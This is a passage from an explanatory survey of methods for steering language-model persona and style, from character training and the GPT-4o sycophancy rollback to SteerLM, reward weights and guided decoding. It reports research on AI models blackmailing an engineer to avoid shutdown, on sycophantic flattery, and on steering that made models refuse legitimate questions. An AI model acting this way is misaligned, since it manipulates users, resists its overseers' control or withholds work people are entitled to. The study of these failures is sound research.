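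This comparison is a little unfair to system prompts, because a prompted model that drops its persona on request is doing what the user asked. The test measures how permanent a persona is. Permanence matters to a company that wants one character for its assistant, but it is a nuisance to a user who wants a plain answer.

In another test, the original model answered the first message in its usual voice. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. The first two rows below show how well a classifier recognised the persona in this second reply, as an F1 score out of 1. The other rows show how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those of another method.

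| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering vectors | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The self-written texts clearly help the persona recover after a turn in another voice. The coherence figures are weaker evidence, because the judge is also the students' teacher model and may rate replies that resemble its own higher, and no people rated the replies. Still, the printed example of steering is poor. It is a sarcastic answer about vaccines that breaks into capitals and joins dozens of words with hyphens.

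The models mostly kept their knowledge after persona training. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell from 67.4 to 65.3 with the loving persona, but to 53.9 with the misaligned one, whose constitution asks for misleading answers. The researchers report no other notable changes, but in their results Qwen lost about seven points on a truthfulness test with each of the two benevolent personas they checked, and gained more than ten on a common-sense test.

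### Starting in pretraining

Character training begins after a model has been trained on most of its text. In Marks and colleagues' account, it selects and refines one of the many characters in that text. If none of them is quite right, the assistant ends up as a patchwork of several. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the character into the pretraining text.

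The training text was 500 billion tokens from the Dolma 3 corpus, and about 10% of the documents, 51.4 million in all, were selected for comment. Half of the selected text, by token count, had been flagged as harmful by a classifier with many false alarms, and the rest was a random harmless sample. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment that judged the text so far by a constitution and cited the relevant articles. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text, but writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours.

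A special "assistant" token precedes each comment and works much like a control code for this one persona. The model cannot use the comment when predicting the rest of the document, so it learns the original text as if the comment were not there.

Chat training then has to attach the assistant to this persona, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. They fine-tuned on 300,000 single-turn chats in which the same Qwen model wrote the answers, again working from the constitution.

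To find out whether the early start matters, they trained several models with 3 billion parameters. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in the last tenth, and one not at all. All had the same chat training. The test was a set of dilemmas in which an AI must choose between two actions, one of them risky, such as hiding faked results in a drug trial so that patients keep a useful medicine.

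| Advantage of comments from the start, in percentage points | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than with late comments | about 4 | 19 |
| Fewer risky choices than with no comments | about 2 | 18 |
| Higher score than with late comments on the hard constitution questions | about 7 | 14 |

The advantage was greater at the larger of these two sizes, though both are tiny by current standards. Late comments were enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

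When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary chat answers instead of matching ones, most of the extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. But the pretraining still had an effect. After they removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21% as often as it did after the full chat training. A model pretrained without the comments never cited it.

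These tests measure values rather than tone, mostly by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, because such small models often hedge when they write freely. The voice of the comments did matter, though, since third-person comments barely improved the constitution score in the smaller models. Another limitation is that a developer who wanted a different character would have to pretrain again.

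### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Maiya and colleagues deliberately made one of their personas sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with everything. OpenAI produced something similar by accident while trying to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to its report *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

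This kind of training uses a weighted sum of several rewards, so adding a new reward reduces the influence of the old ones. Suppose a frank reply gets a main reward of 1.0 and a flattering one gets 0.6 (the numbers are invented). A second reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is 0.3 for the frank reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher overall, 1.4 to 1.3, although its main reward is still 0.4 lower.

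OpenAI believes something like this happened when its update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first post had given a simpler explanation, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before launch, the updated model did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to favour the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

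The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In Maiya and colleagues' tests, a system prompt was a weaker form of control than training, but a company can change it overnight. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating personality problems as a reason to block a release.

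### How far trained character carries over

A persona has to hold in situations its developers never thought to test. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios that offer an AI an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these cases on average, and more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its persona seems to have depended partly on the name.

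The researchers fine-tuned the model on several kinds of data:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with harmless choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about the same as with 85 million |

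Training on thousands of examples of the right choice did surprisingly little to reduce misbehaviour when the examples left out the reasons for it. The advice data looks least like the test, because a user describes an ethical problem and the model talks it through, with no AI in danger of being shut down. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader audit than models trained on near-copies of the test. The quality of the answers was critical. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

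In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still hadn't fully adopted the persona, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model, showed this gap.

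*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for another Anthropic team seven months later, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious approach, training on examples close to the test, improved results on that test but little else. They reached their best results only after trying many versions of the data. Lindsey is describing what usually happens, even though Anthropic had known about the better method for months.

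## One model with adjustable attributes: scores and reward weights as inputs

Character training and ordinary preference training both give every user the same default manner. In preference training, someone who picks the better of two replies weighs how funny, detailed and correct they are, and the reward model combines all of this into one number. The trained model therefore has one fixed compromise among these attributes. A user who would trade some detail for more humour needs a model trained on a different reward.

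Training a separate model for every compromise between attributes takes a lot of compute. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained eleven models with 7 billion parameters, each for a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. This took 102 GPU-hours, while training a single model that receives the balance as part of its input took 9.

Such an input can be a score or a weight. A score sets how much of an attribute the reply should have, so a humour score of 9 out of 9 means the reply should be very funny. A weight sets how much the attribute matters compared with the others. With weights of 90% for humour and 10% for helpfulness, a gain in humour counts nine times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

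### SteerLM: scores in the input

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, extended control codes from names to numbers. They trained a model with 43 billion parameters in four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict a reply's scores. Its examples come from Open Assistant, a set of 48,800 conversations with human scores for each reply. The researchers kept seven attributes and converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9.
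2. This attribute predictor scores the same replies again, along with 348,600 conversations that had no scores.
3. A fresh copy of the base model learns to write each reply from the dialogue history and the reply's scores.
4. The new model writes more replies with the quality score set to 9. The predictor scores them, and the model trains on those too.

The user then chooses the scores. For a funny reply about the painted kitchen, the input would contain the message "I finally finished painting the kitchen", a marker that opens the model's turn, and this line:

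`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

The scores let the model learn from poor replies without imitating them. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model fine-tuned on all of Open Assistant without scores earned 79.7% as many points as ChatGPT 3.5. Adding the human scores raised this to 96.2%. In a later comparison, replacing the human scores with predicted ones added 4.6 percentage points, probably because the predictor applies one standard to every reply, while people's standards differ. The fourth step added only half a percentage point.

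The attribute controls worked, but unevenly. Dong and colleagues gave the model 100 provocative prompts and scored the toxicity of its replies from 0 to 1 with a classifier. As they raised the requested toxicity from 0 to 3, 6 and 9, the average score went from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. Toxicity increased with each setting, as intended, but the replies were mild on average even at the highest.

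Humour changed in jumps. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a setting of 9, but at 6 or lower it replied that it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave an ordinary list at low settings. At 6, it added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it said "By spending it with you, of course!"

### HelpSteer, and a comparison with RLHF

Humour and creativity matter little to the quality of a summary or a factual answer, so for *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the reply. About 200 annotators in the United States scored the dataset's 37,120 replies after taking a training course and a test with 35 sample replies.

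The researchers used these scores to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Raising the verbosity setting lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters. Increasing the complexity setting raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, but the reading-level formula measures word and sentence length and can miss a change in content. In the paper's example, the simple answer to "What is gravity?" mentions the tides, while the complex one mentions the curvature of spacetime.

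On MT Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores answers out of ten, the SteerLM model got 7.54. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained with RLHF on public data got 7.21 and needed five times as much computation. Twelve volunteers compared the two models' answers and preferred the SteerLM model's 62.9% of the time. However, the RLHF model had learned from an older dataset. Without the HelpSteer scores, the SteerLM model got only 6.9, so its lead seems to come more from the new data than from the method. NVIDIA released the model with creativity, complexity and verbosity as adjustable attributes.

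Scores can also be cheaper to collect than comparisons. Ten replies need ten sets of scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 judgements. Dong and colleagues estimated that annotation for SteerLM costs about a tenth as much as for RLHF. That estimate probably overstates the saving, because ranking the replies from best to worst gives a result for every pair without comparing each one separately.

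### SteerLM 2.0: making replies match the scores

SteerLM's fine-tuning teaches a model which replies go with which scores, but it doesn't check that a new reply matches the scores the user asked for. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with SteerLM 2.0. Its target is the usual product from Bayes' rule, p(y | x) × p(a | x, y), where a now stands for a full set of scores. An ordinary fine-tuned model supplies the first factor and a reward model supplies the second. The reward model predicts one number per attribute, so the researchers converted each prediction into probabilities over the possible scores. If the predicted verbosity is 2.2, for example, a score of 2 is likely but 3 is also possible.

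The original SteerLM model, q, then writes ten replies to each prompt under the requested scores. Each reply gets the weight

w = p(y | x) × p(a | x, y) / q(y | x, a)

The weight is high if q writes the reply less often than the target calls for. Take the three kitchen replies again, with "cheerful" as the requested attribute and invented probabilities for q:

| Reply | Target, before rescaling | Probability under q | Weight | Share of all weights |
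|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long did it take?" | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 22% |
| "Nice, I bet it looks good." | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 54% |
| "Hooray! Best kitchen ever!" | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 24% |

If q has generated each of the three replies once, an equal share would be 33%. Training therefore makes "Nice" more likely and the other two less likely, including the most cheerful one, which q had been producing too often.

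Two rounds of this raised the MT Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28, but results on two other tests fell slightly, within their margins of error. The researchers trained on only one set of scores: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. So the results can't show whether a user who asks for a different set would get it, which was the original problem.

### A goal reward in preference training

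Preference pairs can teach a model to follow scores too. Ordinary DPO treats the rejected reply as something to avoid, even if it is nearly as good as the chosen one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, a method first published in 2024, instead put a goal score g in the system prompt and rewarded replies for coming close to it:

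R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x, y))²

Here r(x, y) is a judge's score for the reply. Every pair of replies now provides two training examples. Suppose a judge rates cheerfulness out of ten and gives "Hooray! Best kitchen ever!" a 9 and "How long did it take?" a 2. With a goal of 9, their rewards are 0 and −49, so "Hooray!" is the chosen reply. With a goal of 2, the rewards swap, and the neutral question becomes the chosen reply.

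Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's scores for overall quality, not style. Their version of Qwen2-7B had a win rate of 31.2% on a standard test when the prompt asked for a score of 10, 28.7% for an 8 and 25.6% for a 6. A model trained with ordinary DPO reached 24.4% when also asked for a 10, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain. They also trained a model on five scores at once, including honesty and complexity, which suggests that the method could support several adjustable attributes.

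### Reward weights as an input

With weights, the model is trained on a sum of rewards, one per attribute:

r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

The weights are zero or more and add up to one. Suppose a user asks how to get paint off a kitchen tap, and three possible replies have these invented rewards:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Humour | Total at 80% helpfulness, 20% humour | Total at 50%, 50% | Total at 20%, 80% |
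|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.74** | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Instructions with a light remark | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.54 |
| A joke with a hint in it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.70** |

Each set of reward weights favours a different reply. The training software draws new weights for each prompt, gives them to the model as input and uses them to compute the reward, so one model is trained on many trade-offs between attributes.

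Lee and colleagues put the reward weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They asked their model which animals people could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

Results depend on which reward weights are sampled during training. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it gave a much poorer range of compromises. Sampling mostly extreme weights fixed this. Because the best choice is hard to know in advance, Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting the sampling towards the weights that the model currently handles worst.

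#### Weights in the prompt or in the network

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) divides these methods into those that state the weights in the prompt and those that build them into the model's parameters. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, do the latter. They keep the base model's weights W₀ fixed and train one small adapter for each attribute. With λ₁ and λ₂ as the user's reward weights, each adapted layer uses

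W = W₀ + λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the changes that the two adapters make. The same λ₁ and λ₂ also weight the rewards during training.

This gave users a much wider range than putting the weights in the prompt. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weight on helpfulness from one extreme to the other changed the average helpfulness reward by 1.93, compared with 0.30 for the prompt method. The effect was also more predictable, since over ten successive increases in that weight, average helpfulness fell once with the adapters and three times with the prompt. When the researchers varied only the adapters or only the rewards in training, the range shrank to less than 0.14, so both uses of the weights were necessary.

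Lee and colleagues got better results from prompts. Their trained model covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts, even for a pair of attributes it had not been trained on. Neither study tested the other's method, and the models and data differed, so it is unclear how much of the adapters' advantage would remain against MAESTRO.

In another of Karouzos and Aletras's experiments, models solved maths problems while following instructions about format, length or word use. As the weight on correct answers increased from 0 to 1, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy rose from 47% to 95%, while its compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%.

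These are averages, and individual replies can show the opposite. For a question about manipulative marketing, the reply generated with equal weights had the lowest harmlessness reward, at 5.8, compared with 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness and 10.6 with all the weight on it.

### Where the dials fail

A user can request any combination of scores, but the model has learned only from the combinations in its data. This may explain why SteerLM refused to tell a joke when humour was set to 6. People asked for a joke usually try to be funny, so many of the low-humour answers in the data may be refusals, and few may be mildly funny jokes.

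Correlated attributes make some combinations especially rare. In HelpSteer2's data, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so there are few examples of replies that are helpful but wrong, or correct but useless. Verbosity should be easier to set separately, since its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06. But annotators agreed less about verbosity (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement) and complexity (0.43) than about helpfulness (0.79), and noisy scores make control less precise.

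Another limitation is that weights matter only when attributes compete. If the funniest reply is also the most helpful, every weighting favours it. Lee and colleagues found little trade-off in a summarisation task, where the rewards for summary quality and faithfulness to the source were nearly independent.

Adding a new attribute is the hardest case. SteerLM, like control codes, then needs new labels and retraining, a problem that Castillo and colleagues call "pre-committing". Reward weights avoid the labelling only if a reward model for the attribute already exists. Lee and colleagues' result on an unfamiliar pair suggests that a model can sometimes apply percentages to an attribute from its name alone.

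If the model has already learned what an attribute's name means, a plain instruction may work better than a number. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Pythia-2.8B on the same conversations, one with plain instructions and one with a SteerLM-style list of tags and levels. The version trained with plain instructions expressed the requested concepts more strongly.

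## Changing word scores while the reply is written

Weighted decoding works on a model that is already trained, whereas a model can follow a tag or a score only if its training prepared it to. At each step, the software raises or lowers the model's scores for some of the possible next words, then chooses one. To get more questions, for example, it can add a bonus to "what", "how" and the question mark.

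### A bonus for chosen words

See and colleagues tested this on a small conversational model that they had trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on Persona-Chat. Write x for the dialogue history, h for the reply so far and w for a candidate next word. The score of the longer reply is

score(h, w) = score(h) + log p(w | x, h) + λ₁f₁(w) + λ₂f₂(w) + …

Each feature f measures a property of the word, and its weight λ sets how much that property counts. The software keeps the 20 partial replies with the highest scores and extends them, a procedure called beam search.

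One feature measures how rare a word is, from 0 for the most common to 1 for the rarest. Adding λf to the log-probability multiplies the probability by e^(λf). At a weight of 3, the rarest word therefore gains a factor of about 20 over the most common one. At a weight of 10, it gains a factor of about 22,000. These are the model's replies to "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment":

| Weight on rare words | Reply |
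|---|---|
| −5 | "Oh" |
| 0 | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| 3 | The same reply, followed by "How long have you been studying?" |
| 7 | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
| 10 | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu…" |

A modest weight improves a dull reply, but a high one overrides the probabilities that keep the sentence grammatical. The weight at which replies turned to nonsense differed from message to message, so a weight that suits one conversation can ruin another. Mistakes also lead to more mistakes, because the model predicts each word from the earlier ones, including any that are misplaced. Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues make this criticism of word-score methods in general in *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (2024).

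Another problem is that each feature applies to individual words, while the attribute usually belongs to the whole reply. A bonus for question words sometimes produced replies such as "Who? When? How?", and a penalty on the same words discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

### The same attributes with tags

See and colleagues also trained the model to use tags, a method they call conditional training. For questions, they used eleven settings from 0 to 10 and arranged the training examples so that, for instance, 70% of the replies at setting 7 contained a question mark. One setting applied to a whole conversation, so the model had to predict when a question would fit. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the share of replies with a question from 1.40% to 97.72%.

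The two kinds of control could interfere with each other. The researchers used weighted decoding to penalise pairs of words repeated from the model's earlier turns, but many questions need pairs like "do you" and "what is". With this penalty, the highest setting produced questions only 79.67% of the time. Applying the penalty only when ranking the finished replies raised this to 99.54%.

Tags failed to control how closely a reply related to the other person's last message. The model learned only a weak connection between the tag and the result. See and colleagues concluded that it could learn simple properties of a reply but not how the reply related to the message. This may not be a general limit of tags, since Hu and colleagues' tagged model later reached 70% accuracy on a similar attribute.

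Weighted decoding did not have this difficulty, because a program can compute how similar each candidate word is to the last message. Without the weighting, when asked "Do you go get coffee often", the model replied that it did when it wasn't playing the piano. With a weight of 5 on similarity, it said "I do, usually at starbucks." At 11, it mostly listed drinks: "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc."

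Weights can force almost any feature that a program can compute for a word, even one with few examples in the training data, whereas tags are limited to what the model has learned. Replies generated with tags mostly stay well formed, however. Tags covered a much narrower range of word rarity than weights did, but they produced less nonsense.

### What people preferred

See and colleagues had people chat with 28 configurations of the model for six turns each. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each configuration on eight qualities. The table gives average scores out of 4 for some of them, and question rates, which the researchers measured separately on test dialogues.

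| Model | Replies with a question | Engaging | Makes sense | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 80.9% | 2.35 | 3.40 | 1.81 |
| Less repetition | 50.0% | 2.89 | 3.68 | 2.50 |
| Less repetition, question tag at 7 | 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.53 | 2.42 |
| Less repetition, question tag at 10 (adjusted) | 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.52 | 2.26 |
| Less repetition, rare-word weight of 4 | 45.5% | 2.99 | 3.63 | 2.49 |
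| Less repetition, rare-word weight of 8 | 26.7% | 2.40 | 2.91 | 1.86 |
| Humans | 28.8% | 3.31 | 3.84 | 3.40 |

Reducing repetition helped most. Without it, nearly half the word pairs in the model's replies had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with about 5% in human conversations.

People found the model most engaging when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, more than twice the human rate. However, individual ratings varied by about 0.9 points, so with roughly 100 ratings per model, the gap between 2.89 and 3.07 could be due to chance. The task also favours questions because two strangers have to get to know each other.

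This model scored 3.1 for engagingness, as did the winner of a 2018 competition on the same task. The winner had learned from about 12 times as much text, so control could make up for a large difference in training data, at least on this one rating. The model was still far less human-like than a person.

Ratings of single conversations did not show the full benefit of rarer words. When crowdworkers compared two conversations side by side, 84% found the model with a rare-word weight of 6 more interesting than the one with only repetition control. The figure was 76% for a weight of 4 and 56% for the rare-word tag.

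None of the weights tested for relatedness to the last message did better than a weight of zero. After checking 100 replies, the researchers thought a weight of 5 made the model more responsive, but the crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener. Replies at that weight had rarer words and made less sense, which may have bothered the crowdworkers more than it bothered the researchers.

### Small models in place of word lists

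A word list works for questions but is too crude for a tone such as cheerfulness. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment for each candidate word:

p(w | x, h, a) ∝ p(w | x, h) × p(a | x, h, w)

The second factor is the probability that the finished reply will have attribute a if the next word is w. In the painted kitchen example, the three possible replies begin with different words, so adjusting only the scores for the first word gives exactly the controlled probabilities. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 use small models to estimate the second factor or something close to it. They were tested mainly on continuing texts, but the same adjustment works for a reply.

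#### FUDGE

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to make this forecast directly. They train it on every opening of each labelled text, giving each opening the full text's label, so that it learns which openings tend to lead to the attribute. While the main model writes, FUDGE multiplies the probability of each of the model's 200 most likely next words by the classifier's forecast for the text with that word added.

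In one experiment, the researchers described seven topics by lists of words. The classifier learned to predict whether a given word would appear later in a text. It was trained on 10 million texts written by GPT-2, and nobody had to label them. One text about space opened with "a mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on the list, but it led naturally to the listed word "Earth".

Plain weighted decoding, which adds a fixed bonus to the score of every listed word, often just repeated the list. Human judges found 49% of its texts on topic, compared with 75% of FUDGE's. They rated the fluency of its texts 2.50 out of 5 and that of FUDGE's 4.21.

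Controlling style this way requires labelled text, so Yang and Klein trained the classifier on English sentences labelled for formality to make translations from Spanish more formal. The translations' average formality, as scored by a second classifier, rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but they stayed as close to the human references as before. Restyling the finished translations instead raised formality to 0.97 but cut the word-overlap score from 22.0 to 9.6.

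#### GeDi

A standard classifier has to read every candidate word separately, which is slow with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a small model trained with control codes, as in CTRL. The small model predicts the text once under the wanted code a and once under its opposite ā. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, then

p(a | h, w) = p(h, w | a) / [ p(h, w | a) + p(h, w | ā) ]

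Each run gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so two runs are enough to score every candidate word. GeDi raises each score to a power greater than one and multiplies it by the main model's probability for that word. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the main model alone and 3.1 for Dathathri and colleagues' method.

Comparing codes also helps when the labelled examples are a different kind of text from the one being written. Krause and colleagues trained the small model on film reviews and used it to continue passages from books in a positive tone. When it wrote the text itself, judges thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When it only guided the larger GPT-2, this fell to 2%. The average positivity rating with guidance was 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.18 without it. A word like "cinematic" is common in both positive and negative reviews, so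 the comparison raises its score only a little.

The topic experiments used news stories with four labels. Judges' relevance ratings rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5 for business and from 1.31 to 3.81 for sport. The small model could also guide GPT-2 towards topics outside these four labels, such as "space" or "history", when given the word as a code. This worked well after short, neutral openings but less well after longer ones.

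#### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one model on text with the wanted attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. With z for the raw word scores that a model turns into probabilities, the adjusted scores are

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z⁺ comes from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. If "Nice" is three times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, then α = 1 triples its probability before rescaling. At 3.2, the value used for sentiment, the factor is about 34. To limit the damage, DExperts considers only words that the main model already finds reasonably likely.

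DExperts could control sentiment with about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews. GPT-2 continued neutral openings positively 50% of the time, and DExperts raised this to 94%. The texts became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 29 to 46. For openings that had always led to negative continuations, only 36% of the new continuations were positive. The classifier that measured these results was trained on the same set of film reviews, but human judges also preferred DExperts to the other methods for turning negative openings positive.

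To make text less toxic, Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million harmless ones. With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the method still reduced toxicity substantially. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 that outsiders could use only through an interface showing the 100 most likely next words.

Changing the sentiment of a text can change what it claims. In one rewriting trial, "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became a sentence calling oat milk toxic and bad for the environment, which is strongly negative but hardly the same message.

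| Method | What multiplies the base probability | Labels used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | A classifier's forecast for the finished text | Formality labels on sentences; none for word-list topics |
| GeDi | The attribute's probability under a small tagged model, raised to a power | Film reviews, toxic comments or news stories with class labels |
| DExperts | The expert's probability divided by the anti-expert's, raised to a power | Film reviews by sentiment, or toxic and harmless comments |

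Strong control still reduces fluency. *Air-Decoding* (2023) reports that its method, which tries to balance the adjustments better, reached a topic accuracy of 97% with a perplexity of 31, while GeDi reached 94% with a perplexity of 104. Human ratings in a later study were less favourable to the newer method.

### When the model can simply follow a request

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared these methods with a plain request in the prompt. Three crowdworkers rated each text out of ten. The base version of Mistral, a 2023 model, scored 7.26 for positive sentiment without steering. DExperts raised this to 7.39, while Air-Decoding lowered it to 7.02 and reduced fluency from 7.60 to 6.63. The version trained to follow instructions scored 8.11 when asked for a positive continuation, but 7.49 with FUDGE.

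The margin of error for positivity was about half a point, so the smaller gaps mean little, but prompting also did better on most of the other tasks. This is partly because the classifiers learn from text unlike the model's own. Ashok and Póczos suggest having the model answer the prompts it will face in use, then asking a capable language model to label the answers. This would provide a classifier for any style one can describe, such as that of a "Gen-Z teenager". However, a model that can recognise a style from a description can often write in that style too.

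### Contrasting two system prompts

A plain request has no setting for how strongly it affects the reply. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adds one by running the same model with and without the request, then exaggerating the difference in its word scores. It uses the formula that Fan and colleagues later applied to trained tags. The method needs no special training, because any language model can run without part of its prompt.

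In one example, they told the assistant GPT4All to answer enthusiastically and asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The ordinary answer was a flat summary. With the difference amplified five times, the answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" In a blind test, people preferred the amplified version 75% of the time.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, apply the idea to the default voice of chat assistants. Told to act as a six-year-old and asked for the melting point of iron, a model may still answer "1,538 degrees Celsius". At each step, their method computes word scores under the target system prompt and under a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and combines them:

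z_target + α(z_target − z_default)

With α = 0, the model follows the target prompt as usual. Higher values raise the scores of words that the target prompt makes more likely than the default prompt does. The method has the same form as DExperts, but uses one model as both expert and anti-expert, and needs no labels.

They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on five kinds of task. The results for Qwen2.5-14B show both the benefit and the cost:

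| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the requested reading level, in school grades | 3.36 | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Maths accuracy when playing a weak student | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Maths accuracy when playing a strong student | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Score for obeying rules on format and length | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Off-topic questions refused by a specialist assistant | 33.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% |
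| On-topic questions accepted by the same assistant | 88.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |

The effect is largest where the request conflicts with being a knowledgeable, helpful assistant. An ordinary system prompt barely lowered the model's maths score, while α = 1 cut it by two-thirds. Some of the further drop at α = 2 is probably general damage, because the "strong student" also got worse. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still ignores the prompt.

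They describe the acceptance of on-topic questions as stable, but in their results it fell in all five models as α rose. In Llama 3.1 8B, it dropped from 99% to 44% at α = 2. The contrast had made the model more likely to refuse in general. Replacing the default prompt with a more precise opposite, one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, worked better. Llama still accepted 96% of on-topic questions at α = 3 and refused 63% of ordinary off-topic ones, up from 18%. But it refused only 5% of off-topic questions disguised to trick it, compared with 30% for the default contrast at α = 2.

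Extreme values can also promote words that make little sense under either prompt, because the formula depends on the difference between two scores. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a simple safeguard that excludes any word to which the model assigns a very low probability under the target prompt.

*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) combines the contrast with a small reward model that scores how well each candidate word fits the system prompt. The reward model was trained on about 65,000 pairs of better and worse replies. On a test of varied system prompts, an LLM judge gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an average of 3.25 out of 5 without steering. The reward model alone raised this to 3.43, the contrast alone to 3.68, and both together to 3.95. The contrast, which used no labelled data, therefore improved the score more than the reward model did.

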